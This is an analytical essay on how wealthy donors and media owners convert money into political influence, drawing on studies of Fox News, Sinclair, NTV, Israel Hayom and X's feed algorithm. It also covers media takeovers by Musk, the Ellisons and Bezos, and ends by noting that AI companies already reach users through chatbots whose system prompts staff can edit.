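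In 2022 Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher who wanted to prevent pandemics, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn had never held office, and the spending became an issue in the race. He won about 13,000 votes, or roughly $800 of the super PAC's spending per vote, and finished far behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

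FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterms. Prosecutors later said Bankman-Fried had used money stolen from customers to make more than $100 million in political donations, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Politicians hurried to give his donations away, and a crypto bill he had supported did not pass the Senate. Few donors are criminals, but any new fortune can vanish before the policy its owner wanted is adopted. Recipients may then have to explain why they took the money.

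### Paying for AI policy staff

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the largest early effort to build institutions for AI policy. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and in 2021 it gave the center another $42 million. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. These sums come from Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

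Fellowships work because congressional offices lack technical staff and federal law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work there. By late 2023, three senators leading the chamber's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. It had helped put more than a dozen people close to the officials writing AI rules, for less than a third of what Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent on one losing candidate.

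Critics quoted by Politico said fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a proposal to license advanced AI might have protected large laboratories from competitors. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular offices. The senators' staff said the senators made their own decisions. None of this shows that a fellow changed a bill, and the licensing proposal never became law.

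Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, looked like a success for the wider network. Politico later reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research institute whose staff helped to draft the order. RAND said that funders did not influence its analysis. The network had gone from its first grant to national policy in about five years, much faster than the Kochs. But the policy depended on who was president, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

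It also attracted opponents. By 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch were part of a loose campaign against strict rules for advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once described himself as "freaked out" by such systems, said he was not convinced Congress needed to crack down on them. Industry groups could also form quickly. In November 2025, three months after the super PAC Leading the Future launched, its nonprofit arm announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. Such a group can buy advertisements at once but needs longer to earn officials' trust, whereas at least one Horizon fellow went on to a permanent job with a Senate committee.

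### Speed against durability

A donor's choice between winning a leader's favour and building a network may depend on how soon they want influence. Suppose a leader's favour starts within six months and has an even chance of ending in any given year, so it lasts two years on average. Suppose a network takes ten years to build, then has a 5% chance of losing its influence each year, so it lasts 20 years on average. The network gives ten times as many years of influence, but a donor who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within five years gets nothing from it in time.

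Some favours outlast the friendship that produced them, so the choice between long-term giving and personal ties is less stark. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day, but reopening a closed agency means finding its staff again, and federal judges serve for life. The legal movement achieved most when a president was willing to appoint the lawyers it had trained. A donor close to a leader would also need a list of capable people ready to take the jobs.

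Someone with a new fortune can also pay to join a network that others have built. Barre Seid donated his electronics company to a trust run by Leonard Leo, which received about $1.6 billion from the company's sale in 2021. By then the Federalist Society had already spent 40 years training lawyers. But Seid already shared the movement's aims, while an AI company that wants a particular rule on chips or safety testing may find no established network willing to fight for it.

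## How much media owners change news coverage and votes

A rich person who wants influence can also buy or start a newspaper, a television station or a social network. Owning one changes votes only if the owner changes the coverage and the new coverage changes how the audience votes. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, because they can rarely measure both for the same outlet.

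### What new owners change

In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, which already owned many local American television stations and had a conservative reputation, bought 14 more. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) used transcripts of local news to compare these stations with rivals in the same markets, before and after the sale. Stations in the same market had the same events to report and similar viewers, so a difference in coverage that appeared after the sale was probably due to the new owner.

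The stations Sinclair bought increased the share of airtime they gave to national politics by about 3 percentage points, or a quarter, and cut the share for local politics by about 1.5 points. Their political coverage also moved to the right. This shift was large for local news, where stations differ little in their politics, but small compared with the differences between members of Congress.

Politics was probably not Sinclair's only motive. Its new stations also spent more time on the scandals around Donald Trump, which an owner who cared only about helping Republicans would have avoided. A company with many stations saves money by making one national report and sending it to all of them, whereas a report on a city council is useful in only one place. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) found that the three largest television groups all changed how much their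 stations covered local politics, but not all in the same direction.

The stations lost about 600 households each after Sinclair bought them. A typical news programme had about 25,000, and chance could explain a drop that small. But stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than rivals in the same market. Viewers may take years to leave, or Sinclair may have bought stations that already had smaller audiences.

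Newspaper coverage can also change quickly under a new owner. Rupert Murdoch, whose company also owned the conservative cable channel Fox News, agreed to buy *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2007. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) compared the *Journal*'s weekday front pages with those of *The New York Times*. After the sale, the share of front-page stories about politics rose from 30% to 47% at the *Journal* and from 60% to 67% at the *Times*. The 2008 election gave both papers more politics to report, so subtracting the *Times*'s 7-point rise leaves perhaps 10 of the *Journal*'s 17 points attributable to the new owner. The increase was almost as large when Archer and Clinton left out stories about the campaign.

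The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *So, Just How Different Is Rupert Murdoch's New Wall Street?* (2008) found that the change was visible within four months of Murdoch taking control in December 2007. The *Journal*'s circulation held steady over the following year. Archer and Clinton counted political stories but did not measure whom the stories favoured, so their results show that an owner can change how much a paper covers politics. They do not show whether Murdoch made the *Journal*'s news more conservative.

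Owners can influence coverage without giving formal orders. Archer and Clinton cite research on letters at *The New York Times*, whose owner sent the top editor 156 story suggestions between 1956 and 1962. The editor sometimes passed the owner's memos on to staff as his own.

Other research suggests that owners' politics usually matter little. In a 2010 study of American daily newspapers, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a paper's slant depended mainly on its readers' views and hardly at all on its owner's. Most owners want to make money, and a paper that annoys its readers loses sales. In *Media Ownership as Political Investment* (2020), Grossman, Margalit and Mitts argue that this pressure weakens when an owner does not need a profit. Such an owner can accept losing some readers and keep others by making the paper cheap or free. Someone with an AI fortune could do the same,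 so the average newspaper owner is a poor guide to how they would behave.

### Fox News reached some towns before others

Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than other people, but many were Republicans before they started watching. Researchers needed a natural experiment to separate the channel's effect on votes from its viewers' existing politics.

Fox News launched in October 1996, when local American cable companies had room for only a limited number of channels. Neighbouring towns got it in different years, depending partly on when their cable company signed a contract. By November 2000 about a fifth of towns with cable had it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns. They found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that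 didn't.

They also checked whether the towns that got Fox News had already been moving to the right, and found no extra shift towards Republicans between 1988 and 1996, before the channel could have influenced anyone. Fox News also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it barely covered most Senate races, so it seems to have changed viewers' general politics, not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

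DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Fox News may well have decided the election, but with a margin that small, so could almost any other factor that helped him.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. With better data, the same method gave an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points, roughly a third to a half smaller than the earlier estimate.

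### From viewers to votes: a worked example

The effect was only half a percentage point partly because most people in these towns did not watch Fox News. The persuasion rate shows how strongly an outlet affects the people it reaches, because it counts only those who saw the message and were not already convinced.

The example below uses DellaVigna and Kaplan's lower estimate, before the correction, for an average town with 10,000 adults.

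1. Without Fox News, 5,600 adults vote, 45.3% of them for the Republican. That is about 2,537 Republican votes and 3,063 Democratic ones, and 4,400 people stay at home.
2. When the channel arrives on cable, another 12.7% of adults watch it at least occasionally, or 1,271 people.
3. About three-quarters of adults were not going to vote Republican, so roughly 950 of the new viewers are open to persuasion.
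4. At a persuasion rate of 3.4%, 32 of them change their minds. About 13 would have voted Democratic and 19 would not have voted.
5. The Republican now has 2,569 votes out of 5,619, or 45.7%, a gain of 0.4 points.

Researchers work in the other direction. They observe the gain in vote share and the extra viewers, then calculate the persuasion rate that connects them:

persuasion rate = 1.024 × (change in vote share ÷ change in audience) = 1.024 × (0.0042 ÷ 0.1271) = 3.4%

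The factor 1.024 adjusts for turnout and for the number of Democratic voters, because a voter who switches parties counts for twice as much as an extra voter.

The estimated rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. DellaVigna and Kaplan put it at 3% to 8% when counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour raises it to between 11% and 28%, because the same number of votes is then attributed to a much smaller audience. The audience figures also come from only 568 towns. Even the lowest of these estimates is about three times the highest estimate for presidential television advertising, although the later correction would reduce it.

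A randomised experiment produced a similar rate. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave some households free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, which leans left, and others free subscriptions to *The Washington Times*, which leans right. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that the *Post* persuaded about 11% of its new readers who would not otherwise have voted Democratic. Readers of the *Times* also moved towards the Democrat, though chance could explain their shift. An owner therefore can't assume that readers will move in the direction of a paper's slant.

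### Low channel numbers and a growing audience

By the mid-2000s almost every cable customer could watch Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared towns where it had different channel numbers. People flicking through channels watch more of those with low numbers, and Fox News might be number 25 in one town and 65 in another, largely because of which slots were free when it arrived.

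A typical improvement in Fox News's position in the cable lineup made people watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among those who watched more because of the better position, the Republican presidential vote rose by 0.3 points. The channel's cable position did not predict how an area had voted in 1996 or how much satellite customers in the same area watched Fox News. Satellite companies used one national channel list, so this suggests that cable companies did not give Fox News better positions in conservative areas. If they had, satellite customers there should have watched more of it too.

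Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels, how those channels influence their political views, and how they vote. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have reduced the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox News gained viewers and moved further to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the later effects were "larger than we expected".

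The 2008 estimate seems too high. John McCain, the Republican candidate, lost by about 7 points. If Fox News added 6.34 points to his vote share, and those votes would otherwise have gone to Barack Obama, he would have lost by about 20 points without it, the largest defeat since 1972. The estimate for 2000 is consistent with the result of a separate method, but the later estimates rely more on the model's assumptions about how small changes in viewing add up.

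### Television in Italy and Russia

Silvio Berlusconi built a group of commercial television channels in Italy in the early 1980s and first ran for office in 1994. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) compared places that could receive the channels before 1985 with places that got them later. The delay was partly due to hills blocking the signal. In 1994 Berlusconi's party won roughly one percentage point more of the vote in places that had received the channels early, and the advantage lasted for five elections.

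Berlusconi's channels showed almost no news in their early years. Durante and colleagues found that people who grew up watching their light entertainment were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on literacy and numeracy tests. They suggest that these viewers were more open to Berlusconi's simple, populist language. An owner might therefore gain votes without slanting any news, but the effect took a decade to appear, so it would be hard to plan on.

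In Russia, one television channel had a much larger effect. Before the December 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of Russians could receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places with and without its signal. They estimate that NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

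NTV may have mattered so much because viewers had no other national channel that criticised the government and did not yet know the new parties well. But NTV's influence over voters did not protect its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, who lost control of the channel to the state-backed gas company Gazprom in 2001.

### A billionaire's free newspaper in Israel

*Israel Hayom* is the clearest case of a rich person using the news to win votes. Sheldon Adelson, an American casino owner and major Republican donor, launched the Hebrew newspaper in July 2007, encouraged by Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of Israel's opposition. Workers handed it out free at stations, shopping centres and road junctions. About 20% of Israelis were reading it by the end of 2008, and by late 2010 it had caught up with the country's leading daily.

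Giving the paper away helped it reach people who disagreed with it. More than half of left-wing Israelis read it at least once a week, according to Grossman and colleagues. They compared changes in voting between places where readership grew a lot and places where it grew little. Because the distributors might have favoured areas already moving to the right, the researchers also predicted the paper's growth from how many people read rival papers before it launched, and got similar results.

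Right-wing parties won 2.1 percentage points more of the vote where the newspaper's readership was high than where it was low, according to *Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, a summary by the same researchers on The Journal of Politics blog. Turnout didn't change, so the newspaper seems to have won votes for these parties by changing minds, particularly about security and Netanyahu's qualities as a leader.

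*Israel Hayom* lost about $190 million in its first seven years. If it moved 2% of voters nationally in both 2013 and 2015, it moved about 160,000 of the 8 million votes in the two elections, at roughly $1,200 each. This is similar to the high end of what it costs to switch a vote with television advertising in a US House race. The true cost may be lower, because Grossman and colleagues think their method understates the newspaper's national effect.

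The newspaper also gave Prime Minister Netanyahu a strong reason to protect Adelson's interests, although the two men were already allies. Call records for 2012 to 2015 show that Netanyahu spoke to Adelson about three times a month and to the newspaper's editor about six times a month. Grossman and colleagues write that Netanyahu called an early election in December 2014 to stop a bill that threatened the newspaper.

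### What social media feeds do

The owner of a social network can influence what people see without employing journalists, by changing the algorithm that chooses and orders posts. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw a different mix of political posts and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Related studies of exposure to posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

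Turning an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before. In the summer of 2023 they paid nearly 5,000 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among those who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

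| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Like participants in the Meta study, users who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. But the algorithm is X's default, and the researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways that made them react more strongly to a change of feed.

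The experiment did not measure votes, and participants' party loyalties did not change. The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from Musk, because the experiment tested the algorithm only under his ownership. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before he bought the company. In the experiment, conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, and liberal posts outnumbered them in both. The feeds differed more in posts by news organisations, which made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one.

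A determined owner could probably do more. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down users' feeds, which changed how those users felt about the opposing party.

### Why an outlet can do more than a burst of advertisements

Campaign advertisements seem to move more votes per minute of viewing than Fox News does. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's study of presidential elections, 22 extra 30-second advertisements, or 11 minutes of viewing, added about a quarter of a point to a candidate's vote share. In Martin and Yurukoglu's study, an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, or more than two hours over a year, added 0.3 points.

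People choose to spend far more time with a news outlet than with campaign advertisements. By 2008 Americans were watching Fox News for about an hour a week on average, or some 50 hours a year. An outlet also still reaches its audience on the day before the election, so it matters less if each report's effect fades within a week or two. It can help candidates at every level at once, as Fox News did in Senate races. It can also choose which subjects people think about, whereas an advertisement has to compete with whatever is in the news.

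Repeated exposure may also reinforce itself. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, someone who watches a conservative channel becomes slightly more conservative, so they enjoy the channel more and watch more of it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect of Fox News was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. The effect should have shrunk if viewers had only needed time to notice the channel's bias and allow for it.

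### How long it takes, and when audiences leave

The largest effects appeared years after the outlets started.

| Outlet | Election | Years since launch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 2000 | 4 | 0.3 to 0.7 points more for Republicans in towns that had it |
| Fox News | 2008 | 12 | 6.3 points more for Republicans nationwide, according to a model |
| NTV | 1999 | 6 | 8.9 points less for the government's party |
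| Berlusconi's channels | 1994 | At least 9 | About 1 point more for his party where people had early access |
| *Israel Hayom* | 2013 and 2015 | 5 to 8 | 2.1 points more for right-wing parties where readership was high |

Most of that time may have gone into gathering an audience rather than persuading it. Enikolopov and colleagues found that watching NTV made Russians more likely to vote for the opposition, even after allowing for how they had planned to vote a month before the election. Someone who buys an outlet with a large, trusting audience could therefore skip the slow work of building one. In July 2026, 1% of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would cover the losses of 37 papers like *Israel Hayom*, at $27 million a year each, but new papers would still need years to win regular readers.

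A new owner has to keep the audience while changing the coverage. Many of the people the owner would need to persuade never watch. In 2000, 38% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26% of everyone else, and the channel had less effect in Republican districts, probably because fewer people there were left to persuade. If the coverage becomes too partisan, the opponents who do watch leave. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that by 2008 Fox News was already slightly to the right of the position that would have won Republicans the most votes. A more centrist Fox News would have attracted about 35 more minutes of viewing a week, but not necessarily more profit, since advertisers and cable companies may pay more for a distinctive audience.

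Competition also limits an owner's influence, and Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. An owner could weaken this limit by buying competitors. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the owner of Fox News alone could have moved the 2008 presidential vote by up to 16 points by changing the channel's politics, while a single owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC could have moved it by up to 29. Under a single owner, viewers who disliked one channel's new politics would have had no independent cable news channel to switch to. Nobody has observed swings of that size, however, and the model does not account for the publicity such a takeover would attract.

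## How quickly media outlets can be bought and put to use

Buying an existing outlet saves the years it takes to build an audience, but it still involves slow steps. The buyer has to bid, raise the money, win over shareholders and regulators, appoint managers and change the output before learning whether the audience will stay. The table gives the main dates for five American deals.

| Outlet and buyer | Bid or agreement | Buyer takes control | First clear political change in output |
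|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post*, Jeff Bezos | 5 August 2013 | 1 October 2013 | October 2024: no presidential endorsement |
| Twitter, Elon Musk | 14 April 2022 | 27 October 2022 | November 2022: Donald Trump's account returns |
| Paramount and CBS, the Ellison family and partners | 7 July 2024 | 7 August 2025 | December 2025: CBS holds back a report on deportations |
| TikTok's US business, Oracle and partners | 25 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | None shown |
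| Warner Bros. Discovery and CNN, the Ellisons' Paramount | 8 December 2025 | 6 October 2026 | None shown |

### Musk and Twitter

Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and offered to buy the whole company on 14 April. A week later he reported financing commitments of $46.5 billion, and on 25 April the board accepted a price of about $44 billion. The American antitrust waiting period ran out in early June. Musk could probably have owned Twitter by the end of the summer, but in July he tried to back out. Twitter sued, and in October, shortly before the trial was due to start, he agreed to complete the purchase.

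Musk made changes within days of taking control. He dismissed the chief executive on 27 October, cut about half the staff the following week and restored Trump's account on 19 November. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had altered the algorithm to show Musk's posts to many more people, after one of his posts drew a smaller audience than one by President Biden. Many advertisers left, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

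Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, 21 months after taking over Twitter, which he renamed X. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from around that date. The timing could mean that X changed its algorithm to favour its owner. But a gunman had wounded Trump the same day, so interest in Musk's posts might have jumped anyway.

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 without using AI wealth. He sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares that year, banks lent $13 billion, and other investors supplied several billion more. AI wealth helped later, when the network, by then renamed X, was struggling. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in a share exchange that valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts and xAI at $80 billion. The deal required no cash and gave Twitter's investors part of an AI company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so X now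 belongs to a much larger company that can afford to run it at a loss.

### The Ellisons and CBS

David Ellison, the son of Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, agreed in July 2024 to merge his film company, Skydance, with Paramount, the owner of CBS. The money was ready, but CBS holds broadcasting licences, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to approve the new owner, which took about a year. Three weeks before the approval, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS of editing an interview with Kamala Harris to help her. Paramount denied any connection with the merger. Skydance also promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. While the deal was pending, the government had more power than the buyer.

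Two months after taking control, Ellison put Bari Weiss in charge of CBS News. Weiss had founded *The Free Press*, an opinion and news site critical of liberal media. Paramount bought the site at the same time for a reported $150 million. In December 2025 Weiss held back a finished report by the programme *60 Minutes* about men the Trump administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador. She said it needed more reporting, while the correspondent called the decision political. CBS broadcast the report in January. The delay is clear evidence that new management intervened, but it doesn't show that CBS's coverage moved to the right overall. Showing that would require comparing CBS with rival networks, as researchers did for Sinclair's local stations.

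CBS's audience figures are poor, though most of the people reporting them dislike the new management. In March, Techdirt published *CBS News Under Bari Weiss Sees Worst Ratings In Quarter Century* (2026). CBS pointed to a 1% year-on-year gain for its evening news in the second quarter, but the media newsletter Status called the wider picture grim, according to Raw Story's *'Grim picture' for Bari Weiss as CBS News ratings continue to 'crumble'* (2026). In September, the new season of *60 Minutes* opened with 7.9 million viewers, its smallest audience in decades, according to *CBS News is in a downward spiral* (Benson, 2026). Broadcast news had been losing viewers for years before Ellison arrived, so these figures alone cannot show how many left because of Weiss.

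### From CBS to CNN

Paramount began making private offers for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, in September 2025. Warner's board preferred Netflix, which wanted the film studio and streaming service but not CNN. On 8 December Paramount appealed directly to Warner's shareholders with an offer of $30 a share. The board doubted the financing, partly because it relied on a trust that Larry Ellison could revoke. In response, Ellison personally guaranteed $40.4 billion on 22 December. Netflix withdrew in February 2026, when the price rose too high.

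Regulators and courts took up most of the next seven months. A dozen Democratic state attorneys general sued in July to block the deal and settled in September, according to *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (Fischer, 2026). At least one of them admitted that they had wanted to make Ellison sell CBS and CNN. They did get a promise of an independent five-person board to oversee the company's news operations, as The A.V. Club's *Ellison insists CNN will remain independent, just like CBS* reports. ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026) puts the price at $81 billion rather than $110 billion, presumably because it leaves out Warner's debts.

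The combined company, now called Skydance, has made few visible changes at CNN. Mark Thompson, who already ran the network, told staff on 5 October that he would stay. *Ellison Leaves His Mark* (Darcy, 2026) reports that Weiss had been expected to take on CNN as well but did not, and that Thompson, whose current contract ends in 2027, had yet to sign a new one. Thompson and Weiss both report to Ellison and his co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, according to Dunya News' *CNN CEO Mark Thompson to continue in his leadership roles* (2026).

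Folkenflik and Elliott report in *CNN is getting new owners with close ties to Trump* (2026) that some journalists fear pressure on their coverage. So far, the fear is about what David Ellison might do. According to *David Ellison’s CNN Challenge Is Already Here* (Katz, 2026), Ellison dined at the White House in late September as Trump was imposing a ban on CNN, so their friendship had not protected the network by then.

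### How much of the money came from AI

The Ellison family committed the money for Paramount 14 months before Oracle's share price jumped in September 2025, so that jump cannot have paid for the deal. But by the time of the commitment, Oracle's shares had already risen by about 70% since the end of 2022, partly because investors expected AI companies to rent its computers.

The AI boom mattered more for Warner. When Larry Ellison gave his $40.4 billion guarantee, his trust owned about 1.16 billion Oracle shares worth roughly $225 billion, so the guarantee put about 18% of the holding at risk. At the price of late 2022, the shares would have been worth about $95 billion, and the same guarantee would have put about 43% at risk. Warner's board had already doubted his backing once and might not have accepted a guarantee backed by a much smaller fortune.

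Ellison's guarantee, backed by AI wealth, made the bid believable, but lenders and foreign governments supplied most of the money. Under the December plan, the family was to put in about $11.8 billion and three Gulf state funds $24 billion. Fischer reports that Paramount also raised $52 billion in new debt, some of it at nearly 9% interest, and that the combined company owes $87.5 billion. The lenders and governments may limit what Ellison can do with CNN, because losing viewers would be risky for a company with that much debt. The fortune behind the guarantee was also unstable, as Oracle's shares had fallen by about 40% from their September peak by the time Ellison signed it.

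### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban. Trump postponed the deadline several times before approving a plan in September 2025. A new joint venture took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%.

Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's American business, which has about 170 million users, at about $14 billion. Oracle's 15% stake would therefore be worth about $2.1 billion. The price was low because the law forced ByteDance to sell and the president chose among the buyers. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, but the Ellison family doesn't control the TikTok venture.

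Oracle stores the users' data and oversees the security of the algorithm, which the venture is retraining on American data. Within days of the handover, users complained that the app was hiding posts critical of the government. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. The complaints show that some users had little trust in the new owners, but not that anyone had changed the algorithm for political reasons.

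### Bezos and the subscribers who left

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, took control of *The Washington Post* eight weeks after agreeing to buy it, because he paid cash and the business had no broadcasting licence. He then left its politics largely alone for 11 years. On 25 October 2024, 11 days before the presidential election, the paper announced that it would not endorse a candidate. Bezos had blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris that the opinion staff had drafted.

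NPR reported that about 250,000 people, roughly a tenth of the paper's digital subscribers, cancelled their subscriptions within days. In February 2025 Bezos told the opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets, and another 75,000 cancelled within two days. A year later the paper laid off about a third of its staff. It had been losing money before 2024, so the cancellations were not the only reason for the layoffs.

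If each lost subscriber had paid $100 a year, the 325,000 cancellations would cost about $33 million a year, which Bezos, who is worth more than $200 billion, can easily afford. But he can no longer influence those readers through the paper. Subscribers can cancel within hours of an owner's decision, and the readers who stay are those who needed less persuading.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

Apart from xAI's purchase of X, AI companies have bought very little media themselves. On 2 April OpenAI (2026) announced the much smaller purchase of TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Sam Altman said he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", and OpenAI promised that TBPN would choose its own guests.

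OpenAI's plans for the show make that promise somewhat harder to keep. TBPN will report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and OpenAI intends to wind down the show's advertising business, according to *OpenAI shifts strategy with acquisition of tech news network TBPN*. Advertising had helped TBPN, an 11-person company, earn $5 million in 2025. Without it, TBPN will depend mainly on OpenAI for money. That gives its hosts a reason to be cautious, though nobody has shown that they have become more cautious.

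TBPN had only 58,000 subscribers on YouTube, but its guests have included the chief executives of Meta and Microsoft. The show could help OpenAI reach investors, executives and perhaps the officials who listen to them, but it would be almost useless for winning an election.

### Berlusconi's three months and fourteen years

On 26 January 1994 Silvio Berlusconi announced in a nine-minute video that he was entering politics. His party, Forza Italia, was days old. It came first in the election of 27 and 28 March with 21% of the vote. He became prime minister in May, having turned media wealth into control of a government less than four months after the video.

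Berlusconi had spent much longer building the television business that made this possible. He started with a local station near Milan in the 1970s, launched the national network Canale 5 in 1980, and bought a second network in 1982 and a third in 1984. Only the state could legally broadcast live across Italy, so his company sent tapes to local stations, which played them at the same time. When magistrates in three regions stopped the broadcasts in October 1984, Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi, issued a decree within days to restore them. Parliament did not legalise the networks fully until 1990.

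Besides airtime, the companies supplied staff. Managers from Publitalia, which sold the networks' advertising, recruited and trained candidates and ran much of the campaign, which is how a new party could find hundreds of candidates in a few months. Someone who bought a television network today would gain its audience at once, but its staff might not be willing to do this work.

Berlusconi also had an unusual opportunity because corruption investigations had destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for decades, leaving millions of conservative voters without a party to support. Early access to his channels added only about one percentage point to his party's vote share, so the collapse of the old parties probably mattered more. His first government fell in December 1994, after seven months.

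### What Hungary's election shows

Hungary's government went much further than any private buyer has. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010, it put loyal managers in charge of state broadcasting. Businessmen close to the party bought private outlets, which the government supported with state advertising. In October 2016 the owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition daily, closed it and within weeks sold its publisher to a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán.

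The last stage was very fast. On 28 November 2018, the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single foundation run by Orbán's allies. A week later, the government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, estimated that his party's allies controlled about 80% of Hungary's media. Reaching that share had taken them roughly eight years, with the state's help.

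Fidesz won again in 2022, after state television gave the main opposition candidate five minutes to speak during the campaign. But in April 2026 it lost to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, which won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Magyar had been a Fidesz insider until February 2024, when he attacked the government in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview drew more than 2 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people. He then campaigned on Facebook and toured small towns, where pro-government media were strongest.

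The result shows that controlling most news outlets can't always save an unpopular government. Many Hungarians were angry about prices, corruption and public services, which they could judge from their own lives, and they could hear Magyar on platforms that Orbán's allies did not own. Still, Fidesz won three elections in a row after starting its media takeover, and might have lost sooner without it. Fidesz had also rewritten the election rules, so nobody can say how many of those victories were due to the media.

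The Hungarian case therefore applies only partly to AI fortunes. A private owner cannot hand out state advertising or suspend competition law, and so should find it harder to control as much of the news as Orbán's allies did. But some AI companies own the kind of digital service that those allies lacked.

### Chatbots as media that AI companies already own

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The company did not have to bid for an outlet or get a regulator's approval to reach them, and it can change what a chatbot tells them much faster than an owner can change a newsroom. Every conversation begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see and that staff can edit in minutes.

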